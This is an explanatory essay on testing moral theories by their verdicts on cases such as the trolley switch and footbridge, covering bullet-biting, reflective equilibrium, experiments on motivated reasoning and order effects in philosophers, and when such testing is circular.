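# Testing Moral Theories by Their Verdicts: the Evaluator's Values, Circularity and Reflective Equilibrium

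## What it means to test a moral theory by its verdicts

Moral philosophers look for general principles that explain why particular acts are right or wrong, and they have produced many rival sets of principles. To choose between these sets, they commonly work out what each one implies about a case and ask whether the implication is acceptable. The evaluator is whoever answers that question, whether a person, a group or even a system. Evaluators have values before the test begins, and those with different values may answer differently. Philosophers disagree about how much this dependence on the evaluator's values damages the test.

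The problem also arises in practice in value loading, the task of giving an artificial agent the values its makers intend. If the makers choose those values by asking which moral theory has acceptable implications, they run the same test with themselves as evaluators.

### Moral theories and verdicts

A moral theory, which some writers call an "ethical framework", is a set of general principles that implies which acts or states of affairs are right, wrong, better or worse. Hooker (2018), in *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, describes how ordinary people come to need one. Someone repays a loan and, when a child asks why, answers that people should keep their promises. If the child then asks why people should keep promises, the borrower must either admit to not knowing or point to something more basic. Hooker holds that a moral theory is an ultimate answer to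 that kind of question.

Utilitarianism is the best-known example. According to its simplest form, act utilitarianism, an act is right when no alternative available to the agent would have produced more well-being overall. A lie, a theft or an injustice is therefore right, on this theory, whenever no alternative would have produced more well-being.

On a rights-based theory, producing the most well-being is not enough to justify an act that would infringe somebody's right. In *The Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) adopted the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's metaphor that rights "trump" utilities, as a trump card beats a higher card of another suit. Thomson allowed that infringing a right might still be justified, but only by some further feature of the act beyond a larger total of well-being.

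A verdict is what a moral theory implies about a particular case. Reaching one takes the facts of the case as well as the theory's principles. A utilitarian, for example, cannot tell whether an official should lie without knowing what the lie would lead to. This is one reason philosophers so often use invented cases, where they can stipulate the facts.

### The switch and the footbridge

The most heavily used invented cases concern a runaway trolley. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each can act so that one person dies instead of five. Foot thought people would say without hesitation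 that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most would be appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man. She wanted to know why people would judge the two cases differently.

Thomson's later versions have become standard. In the switch case, the trolley's brakes have failed and the driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, which will kill him and save the five. Most people think it right to throw the switch and wrong to push the man, according to a New Statesman column (2025).

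Utilitarianism requires the bystander both to throw the switch and to push the man, because one death is better than five. Thomson's theory distinguishes the cases. In both, the agent saves the five by making the trolley threaten one person instead. But pushing someone off a bridge infringes one of his rights, and would do so even if he landed unhurt. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. If the trolley somehow missed the workman, the bystander would have done him no wrong. On her account, the bystander may therefore turn the trolley but may not push the man.

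Utilitarianism and Thomson's theory agree that throwing the switch is permissible, though Thomson doubted that morality requires it. An evaluator choosing between them will learn more from the footbridge case.

### The test as an argument

With V standing for a verdict, the test has three lines:

1. The theory implies V.
2. V is unacceptable.
3. So the theory is false.

If the theory in the first line is utilitarianism and V is "it is right to push the man", the argument is one of the standard objections to utilitarianism. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2005) sets out the same pattern almost word for word and calls it effective as long as nobody challenges the judgement about the case. He adds that the argument does nothing to establish that the judgement is correct and gives no hint of what a better theory would look like.

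This way of arguing is very common. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, observes that a philosopher who wants to discredit a moral theory is as likely as not to use it. He cites similar remarks by others, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who calls it the most common way of choosing among moral theories. Philosophers apply other standards too. Richard Brandt, in a passage that appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Standards of Evaluation*, required that a theory be intelligible, consistent, compatible with known facts and precise enough to have definite implications. But he considered it more important that those implications be acceptable to thoughtful people of reasonably wide experience, a standard that explicitly refers to the evaluators.

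If "unacceptable" means only that the evaluator dislikes V, or that most people reject it, the conclusion does not follow, because people can dislike or reject something true. The argument is valid only if the second line means that V is mistaken, that is, that it is not right to push the man. So the second line is a moral claim that the evaluator has to make.

One can also dispute the first line. In H. J. McCloskey's well-known example against utilitarianism, a sheriff can prevent a riot, and hundreds of deaths, only by framing an innocent man. A utilitarian will reply that the fraud might come to light and destroy confidence in the law, in which case framing the man would not have the best consequences. McCloskey answered by adding that the sheriff has first-rate evidence that nobody will find out, which defeats the reply. The footbridge case includes similar stipulations. The man's weight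 is certain to stop the trolley and, in Singer's telling, the bystander is too light to stop it by jumping instead. Real life offers no such certainties, and Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, held that fanciful examples lose much of their force for that reason. Still, if the facts are as stipulated, utilitarianism does imply that the man should be pushed, and the only remaining question is whether that is acceptable.

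### Two evaluators

Suppose two people agree on all this. One is sure that pushing the man is wrong and concludes that utilitarianism is false. The other is sure that utilitarianism is true and concludes that pushing the man is right. Both reason validly from the shared premise that if utilitarianism is true, the push is right, and they disagree only about the second line.

Philosophers say that the second person bites the bullet, which means keeping a theory and accepting a verdict that first seemed unacceptable. Singer does this when he writes, in a passage quoted by Hauskeller (2015), that the reasoning that favours throwing the switch "should also lead us to push the stranger". J. J. C. Smart did the same with the sheriff in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). McCloskey had described him as "happy" to accept that the sheriff should frame the innocent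 man, and Smart objected that he was not happy about it. But he also found the alternative unpalatable, since it meant that one must sometimes choose the greater misery, perhaps hundreds of painful deaths.

Smart's position shows that someone can accept a theory's unwelcome verdict without a change of feeling. He thought that people would rightly dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to do what the sheriff should do on the utilitarian view, and that a utilitarian might prefer to be too squeamish to do it. Eggleston generalizes a similar thought, arguing that a theory can be in harmony with a moral reaction either by implying that the reaction is correct or by approving of people's having it. If a horror of pushing people off bridges generally makes life go better, utilitarianism can approve of the horror while implying that it is mistaken in this one case. An evaluator who finds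 the push unacceptable may well reply that she was asking whether the push is wrong, not whether her horror of it is useful.

Sprigge points out that if utilitarian precepts never clashed with what comes naturally to ordinary people, utilitarianism could not claim to offer a critique of accepted morality. A theory that had to match every existing judgement could not correct any of them. But W. D. Ross, whom Eggleston quotes, thought it absurd to ask people to give up their apprehension of what is right and wrong for the sake of a theory. He compared it to asking them to repudiate their experience of beauty because a theory of beauty left no room for it. Each argument has force against an extreme position, but neither settles which way to reason about the footbridge case.

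Our two evaluators can disagree without either of them judging carelessly. Philosophers try to exclude careless judgements by admitting only considered judgements, which are moral judgements that a person makes while informed, calm and without a personal stake. The idea comes from John Rawls, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises his conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach the right decision. Rawls also set aside judgements that people make with hesitation. These conditions would disqualify a bystander's cousin or somebody in a panic, but both of our evaluators can meet them, because they restrict the circumstances of judging and not the content of the judgement. A considered judgement can also be general, so "one death is a lesser tragedy than five" can qualify just as "it is wrong to push this man" can. The bullet-biter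 relies on the general judgement, so he is still using moral judgement when he sides with the theory, but he trusts a general judgement more than a particular one.

The same person can take different sides at different times. In 1985 Thomson used the three-line test against the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die. The principle implies that the bystander may not throw the switch, since he would be killing one when he could have let five die. Thomson thought he may throw it, so she rejected the principle. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reports that by 2008 she thought she had been wrong to believe the bystander may turn the trolley onto the one, though no new facts about the case had emerged. Without that judgement, her earlier argument lacks its second line and no longer refutes the principle.

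Reflective equilibrium is the best-known response to such conflicts. The term refers both to the state in which a person's judgements and principles agree after each has been revised in light of the other, and to the method of seeking that state. Someone who follows the method does not decide in advance whether to change the theory or the judgement about the case.

### Three claims about value-dependence

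People who notice this often say that you learn only about your own values when you test a theory by its verdicts. They are conflating three claims.

The causal claim is that an evaluator's values influence their judgement. This is a psychological claim, so experiments can provide evidence about it. Smart accepted a version of it when he suggested discounting anti-utilitarian feelings as the product of moral conditioning in childhood. He then conceded that approval of the utilitarian principle might also be due to conditioning.

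The constitutive claim is that judging a verdict acceptable is itself an exercise of one's values. Someone with no moral values could find out how heavy the man on the bridge is, but could not find pushing him unacceptable, because that is already taking a moral position. This claim is about the kind of judgement being made, so no experiment is needed to support it. The causal claim can be true of a judgement when the constitutive claim is not. For example, a person who hates the thought of pushing may talk himself into believing that the man's body would not stop the trolley. His values have then influenced a judgement about weights and speeds, which is not itself an exercise of moral values.

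The no-support claim is that the test therefore gives a theory no independent support. Of the three claims, only this one would make the test worthless, and it does not follow from the other two without further argument.

All judgements have causes, including the reliable ones. A botanist's years of training influence how she identifies a plant, and they make her identification better evidence of what the plant is. To discredit a judgement by its causes, one has to show that those causes tend to produce errors, and in ethics that takes a moral argument as well as a psychological one. Singer thinks the causes of the usual reaction to the footbridge case do discredit it, but he says that data about the brain cannot by themselves prove any moral view right or wrong.

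The constitutive claim does not establish that conclusion either. It rules out judgements that are independent of all the evaluator's values, but leaves open that a judgement might be independent of the theory under test. Somebody who has never met a theory of rights can judge that it is wrong to push the man. The judgement expresses her values, but she did not derive it from Thomson's theory, so its agreement with the theory is not guaranteed in advance. Agreement would be guaranteed if she had worked out her answer from the theory, and counting that answer in the theory's favour would be circular. Thomson warned against a small circle of this kind in her own subject. If your reason for thinking that the workman on the side track has no right against being hit is that the bystander may turn the trolley, you cannot then explain why the bystander may turn it by saying that the workman has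 no such right.

An evaluator's own theory does not always pass the test comfortably. Smart was a committed utilitarian, but by his own account McCloskey's sheriff case left him somewhat sympathetic to testing principles by cases. He came to suspect that no possible ethical theory would fit all of his attitudes. This could not have happened if the test simply confirmed whatever theory the evaluator already held.

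None of this proves that the test does give support. Smart's discomfort shows that his values conflicted, but it does not show which of them was correct. A defender of the no-support claim can still supply the missing premise, for instance that nobody has given a reason to think our values are accurate. The two evaluators at the footbridge also remain a problem for anyone who trusts the test. Each can run it honestly and become more confident in a theory that the other has rejected. If there is a single truth about whether to push the man, at least one of them has become more confident of something false.

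## How an evaluator's values and theories shape the judgement of a case

Experiments can test the causal claim that an evaluator's values influence which verdicts they accept. Psychologists can change a detail of a case that most people think should not matter and see whether people with different politics react differently. They can also test whether judging a case alters the principles people accept, or whether training in philosophy makes judgements steadier. These experiments are easy to over-interpret, because a judgement may shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

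### The name of the man on the bridge

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours, often without noticing the bias. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) looked for it in people's choice between two kinds of moral theory. On consequentialist theories, such as utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. On deontological theories, some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. The team suspected that people appeal to whichever kind of theory supports the conclusion that suits their politics.

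The researchers first needed a detail that people would agree was irrelevant. They asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count when someone decides whether to harm one person for a greater good. Most said that race (87%) and nationality (87%) should not count, but only 38% said this of age. The answers did not vary reliably with the students' politics.

In the first experiment, 88 students read a version of the footbridge case in which throwing a large man in front of the trolley saves a hundred people. Half read that the man was named Tyrone Payton, which the team expected Americans to associate with a Black man, and that the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. The other half read that he was named Chip Ellsworth III and that the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated whether the sacrifice was justified and moral, and how far they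 agreed with general statements for and against sacrificing innocent people. The team combined these ratings into a single consequentialism score.

Liberal students scored higher when the victim was Chip than when he was Tyrone, while the more conservative students gave much the same answers for both. This difference between the groups had a p-value of .03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if politics did not affect how people reacted to the names.

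The liberals might have been reacting to the orchestras, so the second experiment varied only the victim's name. Its 176 participants, some students and some adults from a public area in California, read about a lifeboat that will sink unless somebody throws out a man too badly injured to survive. The pattern was the same (p = .03). When asked whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92% of the adults said no.

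The third experiment suggests that the liberals' answers expressed a bias and not a moral view, such as the view that a history of injustice gives the life of a Black man extra weight. Thirty-eight students read both trolley stories one after the other. The liberals again scored lower if they read about Tyrone first, but they then answered the second story almost exactly as they had answered the first (the correlation was .98). Every student also wrote that race should play no part in such decisions. If the liberals had thought that race mattered, they would have treated the two men differently once they had read about both.

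However, the evidence on politics in this third experiment is weak. The sample was small, and the analysis appears to have counted each person's two nearly identical scores as separate observations, since it reports 68 degrees of freedom from 38 people. That would make the result look more certain than it is.

Conservatives showed a bias of their own in the fourth experiment, which the team ran early in the Iraq War with 144 students. The students read about military leaders who ordered an attack knowing it might kill innocent civilians. Conservatives accepted this more readily when Americans killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians (p = .01), while liberals showed no reliable difference. But the two scenarios differ in the attacker as well as the victims. A student who believed the American side had the better cause would have a reason, good or bad, to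 judge the attacks differently, regardless of the victims' nationality.

In the first four experiments the team only measured people's politics, so some other difference between liberals and conservatives might explain the results. In the fifth, they tried to change people's values directly. Ninety-two students unscrambled sentences containing either words such as "patriots" and "flag" or words such as "diversity" and "equal" before reading the military story. When the victims were Iraqi, the first group averaged 4.17 out of 7 for consequentialism and the second group 3.59, but the groups did not reliably differ when the victims were American. This design comes closest to showing that values cause the shift, but the p-value for the whole pattern was .05, the conventional limit for significance.

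The five results are in the same direction, but the samples are small and most of the crucial p-values lie between .03 and .05, so a large independent replication would be stronger evidence than any one of them. The team also combined ratings of the act with agreement about general principles, so it is impossible to tell from the score how much the principles changed and how much the verdict did.

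Even with those reservations, the findings matter for anyone who tests utilitarianism on a case like this. The theory implies the same thing about Chip and Tyrone, but a liberal who reads about Tyrone rather than Chip will probably find the implication harder to accept and so think worse of the theory, while sincerely denying that the name influenced them.

Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2009), in *Motivated Moral Reasoning*, distinguish two ways in which motives can change how people evaluate an act. A motive may affect how accountable they think the agent was, or which moral principles they rely on. When philosophers stipulate the facts of a case, they leave less room for the first kind of influence, since the evaluator cannot easily decide that the agent did not know what would happen, but they do nothing to prevent the second.

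Philosophers usually say little about who the people in their cases are, and psychologists have followed them. Hester, in *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers*, warns that judgements about such characters may not carry over to real life, where people's judgements depend heavily on the identities of those involved, including their own. An evaluator who tests a theory only on anonymous victims avoids the bias that names can introduce, but may learn less about how she would judge real people.

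Not every effect of a victim's identity is a bias. In four studies with 1,116 participants, Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five*, varied whether the person to be sacrificed was guilty or innocent. They used a statistical method that separates people's reluctance to cause harm from their concern for the best outcome. Participants were less reluctant to harm a guilty person, but their concern for the outcome did not change. Many people would say on reflection that guilt ought to matter, but almost none of them would say the same about a first name. Calling an influence on judgement a distortion requires some view about what is morally relevant. Uhlmann and colleagues took that view from their participants, who had ruled out race as a relevant factor.

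### From the case to the principle

In the three-line test, a judgement about a case counts against a principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Horne, Powell and Hummel tested whether ordinary people reason this way without being told to. They used the transplant case, in which someone could save five dying patients by killing one person for the organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. Yet most people also agree, often strongly, that in life or death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

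In the first experiment, 195 people read six short stories online and judged what the characters did. Only one of the two groups read the transplant case, which was its last story. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider with no numbers, which made it hard to remember the answer later. Other statements, some with no moral content, helped disguise the study's purpose. About six hours later, those who returned rated the principle again.

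People who had judged the transplant case agreed less with the principle than the others did, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation straight after the stories and 0.6 after the delay. If the case had only upset people briefly, we would expect the gap to have closed by the evening.

The second experiment, with 373 people, produced the same result and added two groups who rated the principle only after the delay. In these groups too, people who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less (p = .032). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had not read the case would support the principle more strongly about 67% of the time, against 50% if the case had no effect. Nobody had asked these participants to compare the principle with the case, so they seem to have adjusted their view unprompted. Horne and Powell had also found the effect in an earlier experiment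 with the footbridge case, so it does not depend on a single story. But the research teams overlapped heavily, and a replication by others would be more persuasive.

Most participants did not return, and only 67 people in the first experiment and 117 in the second completed both parts. The ratings of those who left did not differ significantly from the ratings of those who stayed, though in the second experiment the differences were not far from significance. The team also did not ask participants about the principle before they read the stories, so it inferred that people had changed their minds from the difference between the groups. That inference is reasonable when participants are randomly assigned to what they read, but less secure when two-thirds of them drop out.

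It is unclear how much the participants gave up. Horne and colleagues concede that some may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of means like killing. People may also accept general principles loosely. Lerner and colleagues (2013) draw on research suggesting that people often endorse false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs", although drakes do not. If people accept "always save the most lives" just as loosely, the transplant case reminded them of an exception and did not overturn a settled conviction. Lerner and colleagues use the research to argue against favouring principles by default whenever principles conflict with judgements about cases.

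A philosopher who has defended utilitarianism for years, by contrast, already knows the transplant case and has an answer ready. Horne and colleagues expect that people with strong convictions, especially publicly stated ones, may deny that the principle applies to the case. Such a person disputes the first line of the three-line test and so never has to give up the theory. Horne and colleagues' experiments therefore show that the test can change the minds of people who are fairly lightly attached to a principle. They were not designed to show whether those people were right to trust the case over the principle.

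### From the principle to the case

The influence may also run in the other direction, with a theory someone already accepts shaping how they judge the case. This would be a bigger problem for the test, because a theory that produced the evaluator's verdicts would be sure to agree with them. The evidence for this influence is weaker because it is mostly correlational.

*Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) found in the first of its three studies that people's judgements of dilemmas varied with how strongly they agreed with moral rules against causing harm. Horne and colleagues cite a similar finding by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who reported in 2009 that agreement with utilitarian principles predicted how people judged dilemmas. These findings would be expected whether people applied their principles to the cases or reacted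 to the cases first and then accepted the principles that fitted. The transplant experiments show that something like the second process does happen.

A third factor can also produce a correlation. Conway and colleagues measured how strongly participants believed that the world is just, in the sense that people tend to get what they deserve. Stronger believers gave fewer utilitarian responses and somewhat fewer deontological ones. The association disappeared once the team controlled for psychopathy, a personality trait that correlated with the belief, so it does not show that the belief shaped participants' judgements.

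To show that a theory shapes judgements, researchers would have to persuade randomly chosen people of the theory and then see how they judged a case that was new to them. The sentence-unscrambling experiment has roughly this form, but its participants saw only a few words about flags, which is very different from being persuaded of a moral theory.

Even if such an experiment succeeded, it would not show that its participants had judged badly, because anyone with good reason to accept a principle ought to apply it. Their reasoning would be circular only if they then cited those judgements as evidence for the principle.

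### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, varied the order in which people read pairs of cases and found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reported that the philosophers' effects tended to be slightly larger overall. These results count against the suggestion that philosophers may be immune to the influences that sway other people because they have practised thinking about cases and know the distinctions involved. Some philosophers regard experiments on students and online volunteers as beside the point for that reason.

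In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested expertise under conditions more likely to reveal its effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always the switch case. The other was either a footbridge case, in which a hiker's heavy backpack helps to stop the runaway boxcar, or a version in which the agent pulls a lever to drop the victim onto the track.

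Participants overall gave throwing the switch an average rating of 3.2 (mildly good) when they read the switch case first and 4.2 (mildly bad) when they read it after a case of pushing or dropping someone. Ratings of the footbridge case changed less, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Order therefore also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the switch came first, 24% gave the switch and the footbridge the same rating, compared with 45% when the footbridge came first.

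Philosophers were no less susceptible to order effects than other academics, in a study large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small advantage. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and showed the same order effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very cases, or who said their opinions had been stable beforehand, did no better. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. This swing was bigger than that of other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 ethics professors, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

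The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. The first programme saves 200 for certain, and the second has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the options in these terms, and others read how many people would die under each. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32% when they described people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

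The psychologist David Mandel has tried to make sense of these answers. He argues that people may take "will be saved" to mean that at least the stated number will be saved, and may read "will die" in the same way. The two descriptions would then differ in substance, and it may be reasonable to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second, but people's answers to the second problem moved towards what the wording of the first had encouraged. They admit that some other rational explanation may exist.

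The trolley results also have a possible explanation. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Sam Rickless suggested that someone who has just read about a push may notice more readily that throwing a switch is an action too, whereas someone who starts with the switch may notice that throwing it only diverts an existing threat. Both features are real and either might be morally important, so a reader who focuses on one has not made a mistake about the case. But whether the bystander may throw the switch cannot depend on which feature the reader noticed first, so the explanation does little to restore confidence in the verdict.

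The order effect seems secure. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later work has confirmed it in philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite two 2013 studies by Kevin Tobia and others in which philosophers were as susceptible as non-philosophers to other influences. One was whether a scenario was about the participant or somebody else, and the other was a smell of disinfectant, though each pushed the two groups in different directions.

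Order and framing effects are evidence that philosophers' judgements are unstable, not that their values distort those judgements. Two people with the same values could disagree about the switch case because one of them read the footbridge case first. These effects would be a problem for the test even if every evaluator had perfect values. The third Chip and Tyrone experiment is different, because the effect of order depended on the participant's politics.

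Holding a moral theory may not protect people from order effects. Replying to a reader's question on his blog, Schwitzgebel recalled that ethicists who favoured consequentialism had tended to show larger order effects than those who favoured deontology or virtue ethics. If the consequentialists had simply applied their theory, on which five deaths are worse than one in either case, order would have made no difference. But he was describing a trend from memory, so this is only weak evidence.

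The order of cases might even have shaped a whole profession's views. In 2008 the philosopher Mike Otsuka discussed Thomson's loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Most moral philosophers thought it permissible to turn the trolley in such cases. Otsuka wondered whether they thought so because Thomson had introduced the loop alongside the ordinary switch case. He gave a class of students a bridge case and then a looping variant of his own, before they had heard of the switch, and most of those who voted judged it impermissible to kill the one. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, and when Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers, they found no strong relationship between the order of cases and the views their authors reached.

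Ezio Di Nucci reported a related result in the same discussion, using a later case of Thomson's in which the bystander could sacrifice himself. People who read that case first did not share the usual view that the ordinary bystander may turn the trolley onto someone else. Thomson had also moved away from that view by 2008. She may have had good reasons, but anyone who wants to follow her should check whether the new case has given them a reason to change their view or only a different starting point.

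### Principles chosen afterwards

Philosophers commonly explain the difference between the switch and footbridge cases by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The man on the bridge is a means, because his body stops the trolley, whereas the death of the workman on the side track does nothing to save the five.

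At the end of their first study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they accepted this principle. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who had read the switch case first accepted the principle, compared with 46% of those who had read the footbridge case first. A second pair of cases, about whether bad luck makes a person more blameworthy, seemed to amplify the effect. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to see a difference between the cases, 70% accepted the principle, compared with 28% when the order discouraged it. By the time they answered, all of the philosophers had read the same cases, and most were already familiar with the principle.

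Schwitzgebel thinks that the order of the cases influenced many of these philosophers' judgements, and that they then rationalized those judgements by choosing a principle to justify them. A reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that this treats a respectable method as a fallacy. Some philosophers believe that we should start from judgements about cases and look for the principles that underlie them. On their view, someone who accepts the doctrine because it fits her verdicts is doing exactly what she should. Schwitzgebel replied that principles reached in this way may well be true, but he worried that they depended on the order of the cases, which the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason.

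His reply seems right but incomplete. Fitting a principle to one's verdicts makes sense only if the verdicts deserve some trust, and a verdict deserves less trust if a different page order would have changed it. Pierce's point still has some force, because it means that adopting a principle late is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

The larger study of 2015 did not reproduce the effect on the doctrine. Among philosophers, 59% accepted it when they read the switch case first and 62% when they read another case first, a difference well within chance. The new study included different cases, and half the participants were told to reflect, so too few philosophers were in conditions like the original ones for a proper comparison. The choice of case did affect another principle. Of the philosophers who had read about dropping a man by lever, 32% said that it is better to harm someone in a personal,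 face-to-face way than at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing him. The evidence that incidental features of a test change philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, and much less secure than the evidence that they change verdicts.

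## When the test is circular and when it is not

Critics often call the test circular because evaluators get back the values they put in, but this charge conflates three faults. First, an evaluator may have derived her judgement about a case from the theory she wants it to support. Second, the same values may have produced both her judgement and her liking for the theory, so she counts one source twice if she treats their agreement as support. Third, she may rely on moral judgement to defend the reliability of moral judgement, which is an example of epistemic circularity. These faults weaken the test in different ways, and the third is by far the hardest to avoid.

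### Derived judgements and shared sources

Suppose a committed utilitarian works out from his theory that it is right to kill the one person in the transplant case. If he then praises utilitarianism for getting the case right, he has only compared the theory with itself.

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) calls an argument "logically circular" when its conclusion is also one of its premises. "p, therefore p" is valid, but it is useless for showing that p, since anyone entitled to the premise already had the conclusion. The utilitarian's argument comes close to this. His premise, which is about a transplant, differs from his conclusion, which is about a theory, but the conclusion is his only reason for believing the premise.

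A shared source is harder to notice. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that nobody may use another person's body without consent. As an adult she finds it obvious that pushing the man off the bridge is wrong, and when she first reads Thomson on rights, the theory appeals to her at once. She did not derive her judgement from the theory, since she made it before she knew the theory. But her upbringing explains both the judgement and the theory's appeal, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

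This does not make her judgement worthless, because her parents may have taught her something true. She can treat her reaction to the footbridge case as a reason to accept Thomson's theory, but she would be wrong to count the theory's appeal as a second, independent reason.

People also call an argument circular when it merely has a premise they reject. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) points out that contested premises are normal in ethics, where many papers begin by assuming utilitarianism or Kantianism. Such an argument may fail to convince people who reject its premise, but that does not make it circular.

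### How much a judgement adds

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes these differences easier to see. Let T be a moral theory and J the fact that an evaluator judges a case in the way T implies. Then:

odds of T after J = odds of T before J × (probability of J if T is true ÷ probability of J if T is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. J supports T if the ratio is above 1 and leaves the odds unchanged if it is exactly 1. So however sure the evaluator feels, J supports T only if she was more likely to make that judgment if T is true than if T is false.

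Suppose T is a rights theory on which it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. An inquirer who gives T a 50% chance of being true (odds of 1) asks two people about the case, and both say that pushing is wrong. The figures here are invented.

| Evaluator (invented figures) | Chance of judging the push wrong if T is true | Chance of judging it wrong if T is false | Likelihood ratio | Inquirer's confidence in T afterwards |
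|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies T to every case | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Has never met T | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |

The inquirer learns nothing from the first evaluator, who would have condemned the push whether or not T was true. The second evaluator also has values, and they are not especially accurate, since she would condemn the push half the time even if T were false. Her judgement still supports T because she is more likely to condemn the push if T is true. If she had judged the push right, the ratio would have been 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, and the inquirer's confidence in T would have fallen to 29%.

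The inquirer can also go wrong by double counting. Suppose he asks her about another case, and the childhood rule that produced her first answer also produces the second. He could have predicted the second answer from the first, so its ratio is 1 and his confidence should stay at 62%. If he treats the answers as independent, he will multiply his odds by 1.6 twice and reach 72%.

Order effects of the kind that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found would make the evaluator's judgments less reliable, which would weaken the test without making it circular. Suppose that the order of the cases decides her answer half the time, as if by a coin toss. The chance that she condemns the push is then 65% if T is true and still 50% if T is false, which gives a ratio of 1.3 and a confidence of 57%.

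A ratio close to 1 is not always a sign of circularity either. Almost every moral theory implies that it is wrong to torture people for fun, so we would expect an evaluator to condemn it whichever of the familiar theories is true. Her judgement can count heavily against an eccentric theory that permits such torture, but it barely helps us choose among the rest.

The example leaves out two difficulties. One is that many philosophers think basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been different. If so, it is odd to ask how someone would have judged had they been different. We can avoid this problem by reading the figures as degrees of expectation, so that 50% is how strongly the inquirer would expect her to condemn the push, supposing that T is false.

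The other, more serious difficulty is that anyone who picks two different figures, such as the 80% and the 50%, has already assumed that moral judgements respond to moral truth, however imperfectly. A defender of the no-support claim will insist that the figures are always equal. The arithmetic cannot prove her wrong, but it shows that she has to establish a strong claim, that we would have made the same judgements whatever the moral truth was.

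### Judges who do not know the theory

The simplest way to avoid derived judgements is to ask people who do not know the theory. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, argues that anyone who uses reflective equilibrium should do this, because the method requires principle-independence. This means that a judgement cannot help to justify a principle if the evaluator derived it from that principle. Rawls ruled out judgements that people reach by consciously applying a principle. Baderin thinks this does not go far enough, because someone who has absorbed a principle may apply it to a case without noticing.

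The requirement does not cover every judgement. A person seeking reflective equilibrium may change her mind about a case because she has come to believe a principle. But when a new principle has implications for a case nobody has considered yet, Baderin says we need a judgement of that case from someone whose view of it is not already influenced by the principle.

Baderin gives three reasons why philosophers are badly placed to provide one. They know how the standard cases bear on the rival principles, and often construct cases with those principles in mind. They may also have an emotional or professional stake in a theory. Baderin suspects that this leads them to adjust their judgements about cases to fit a favoured principle, the reverse of the motivated reasoning that Ditto and colleagues describe. As an example, she cites Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, who argue that Thomson's views on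 self-sacrifice governed how she treated the cases she had designed to examine it. Finally, philosophers may have an unusual temperament. One study found them less willing than equally educated people to accept what seems obvious without questioning it. Baderin infers that they are less likely to react to a case directly, but she knows of no study that tests this.

The evidence for these reasons is weaker than the evidence for order effects, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that philosophers simply apply their principles. Baderin replies that order effects show, at most, that principles do not always override other influences. That is fair, but it leaves open how often philosophers derive their judgements from principles.

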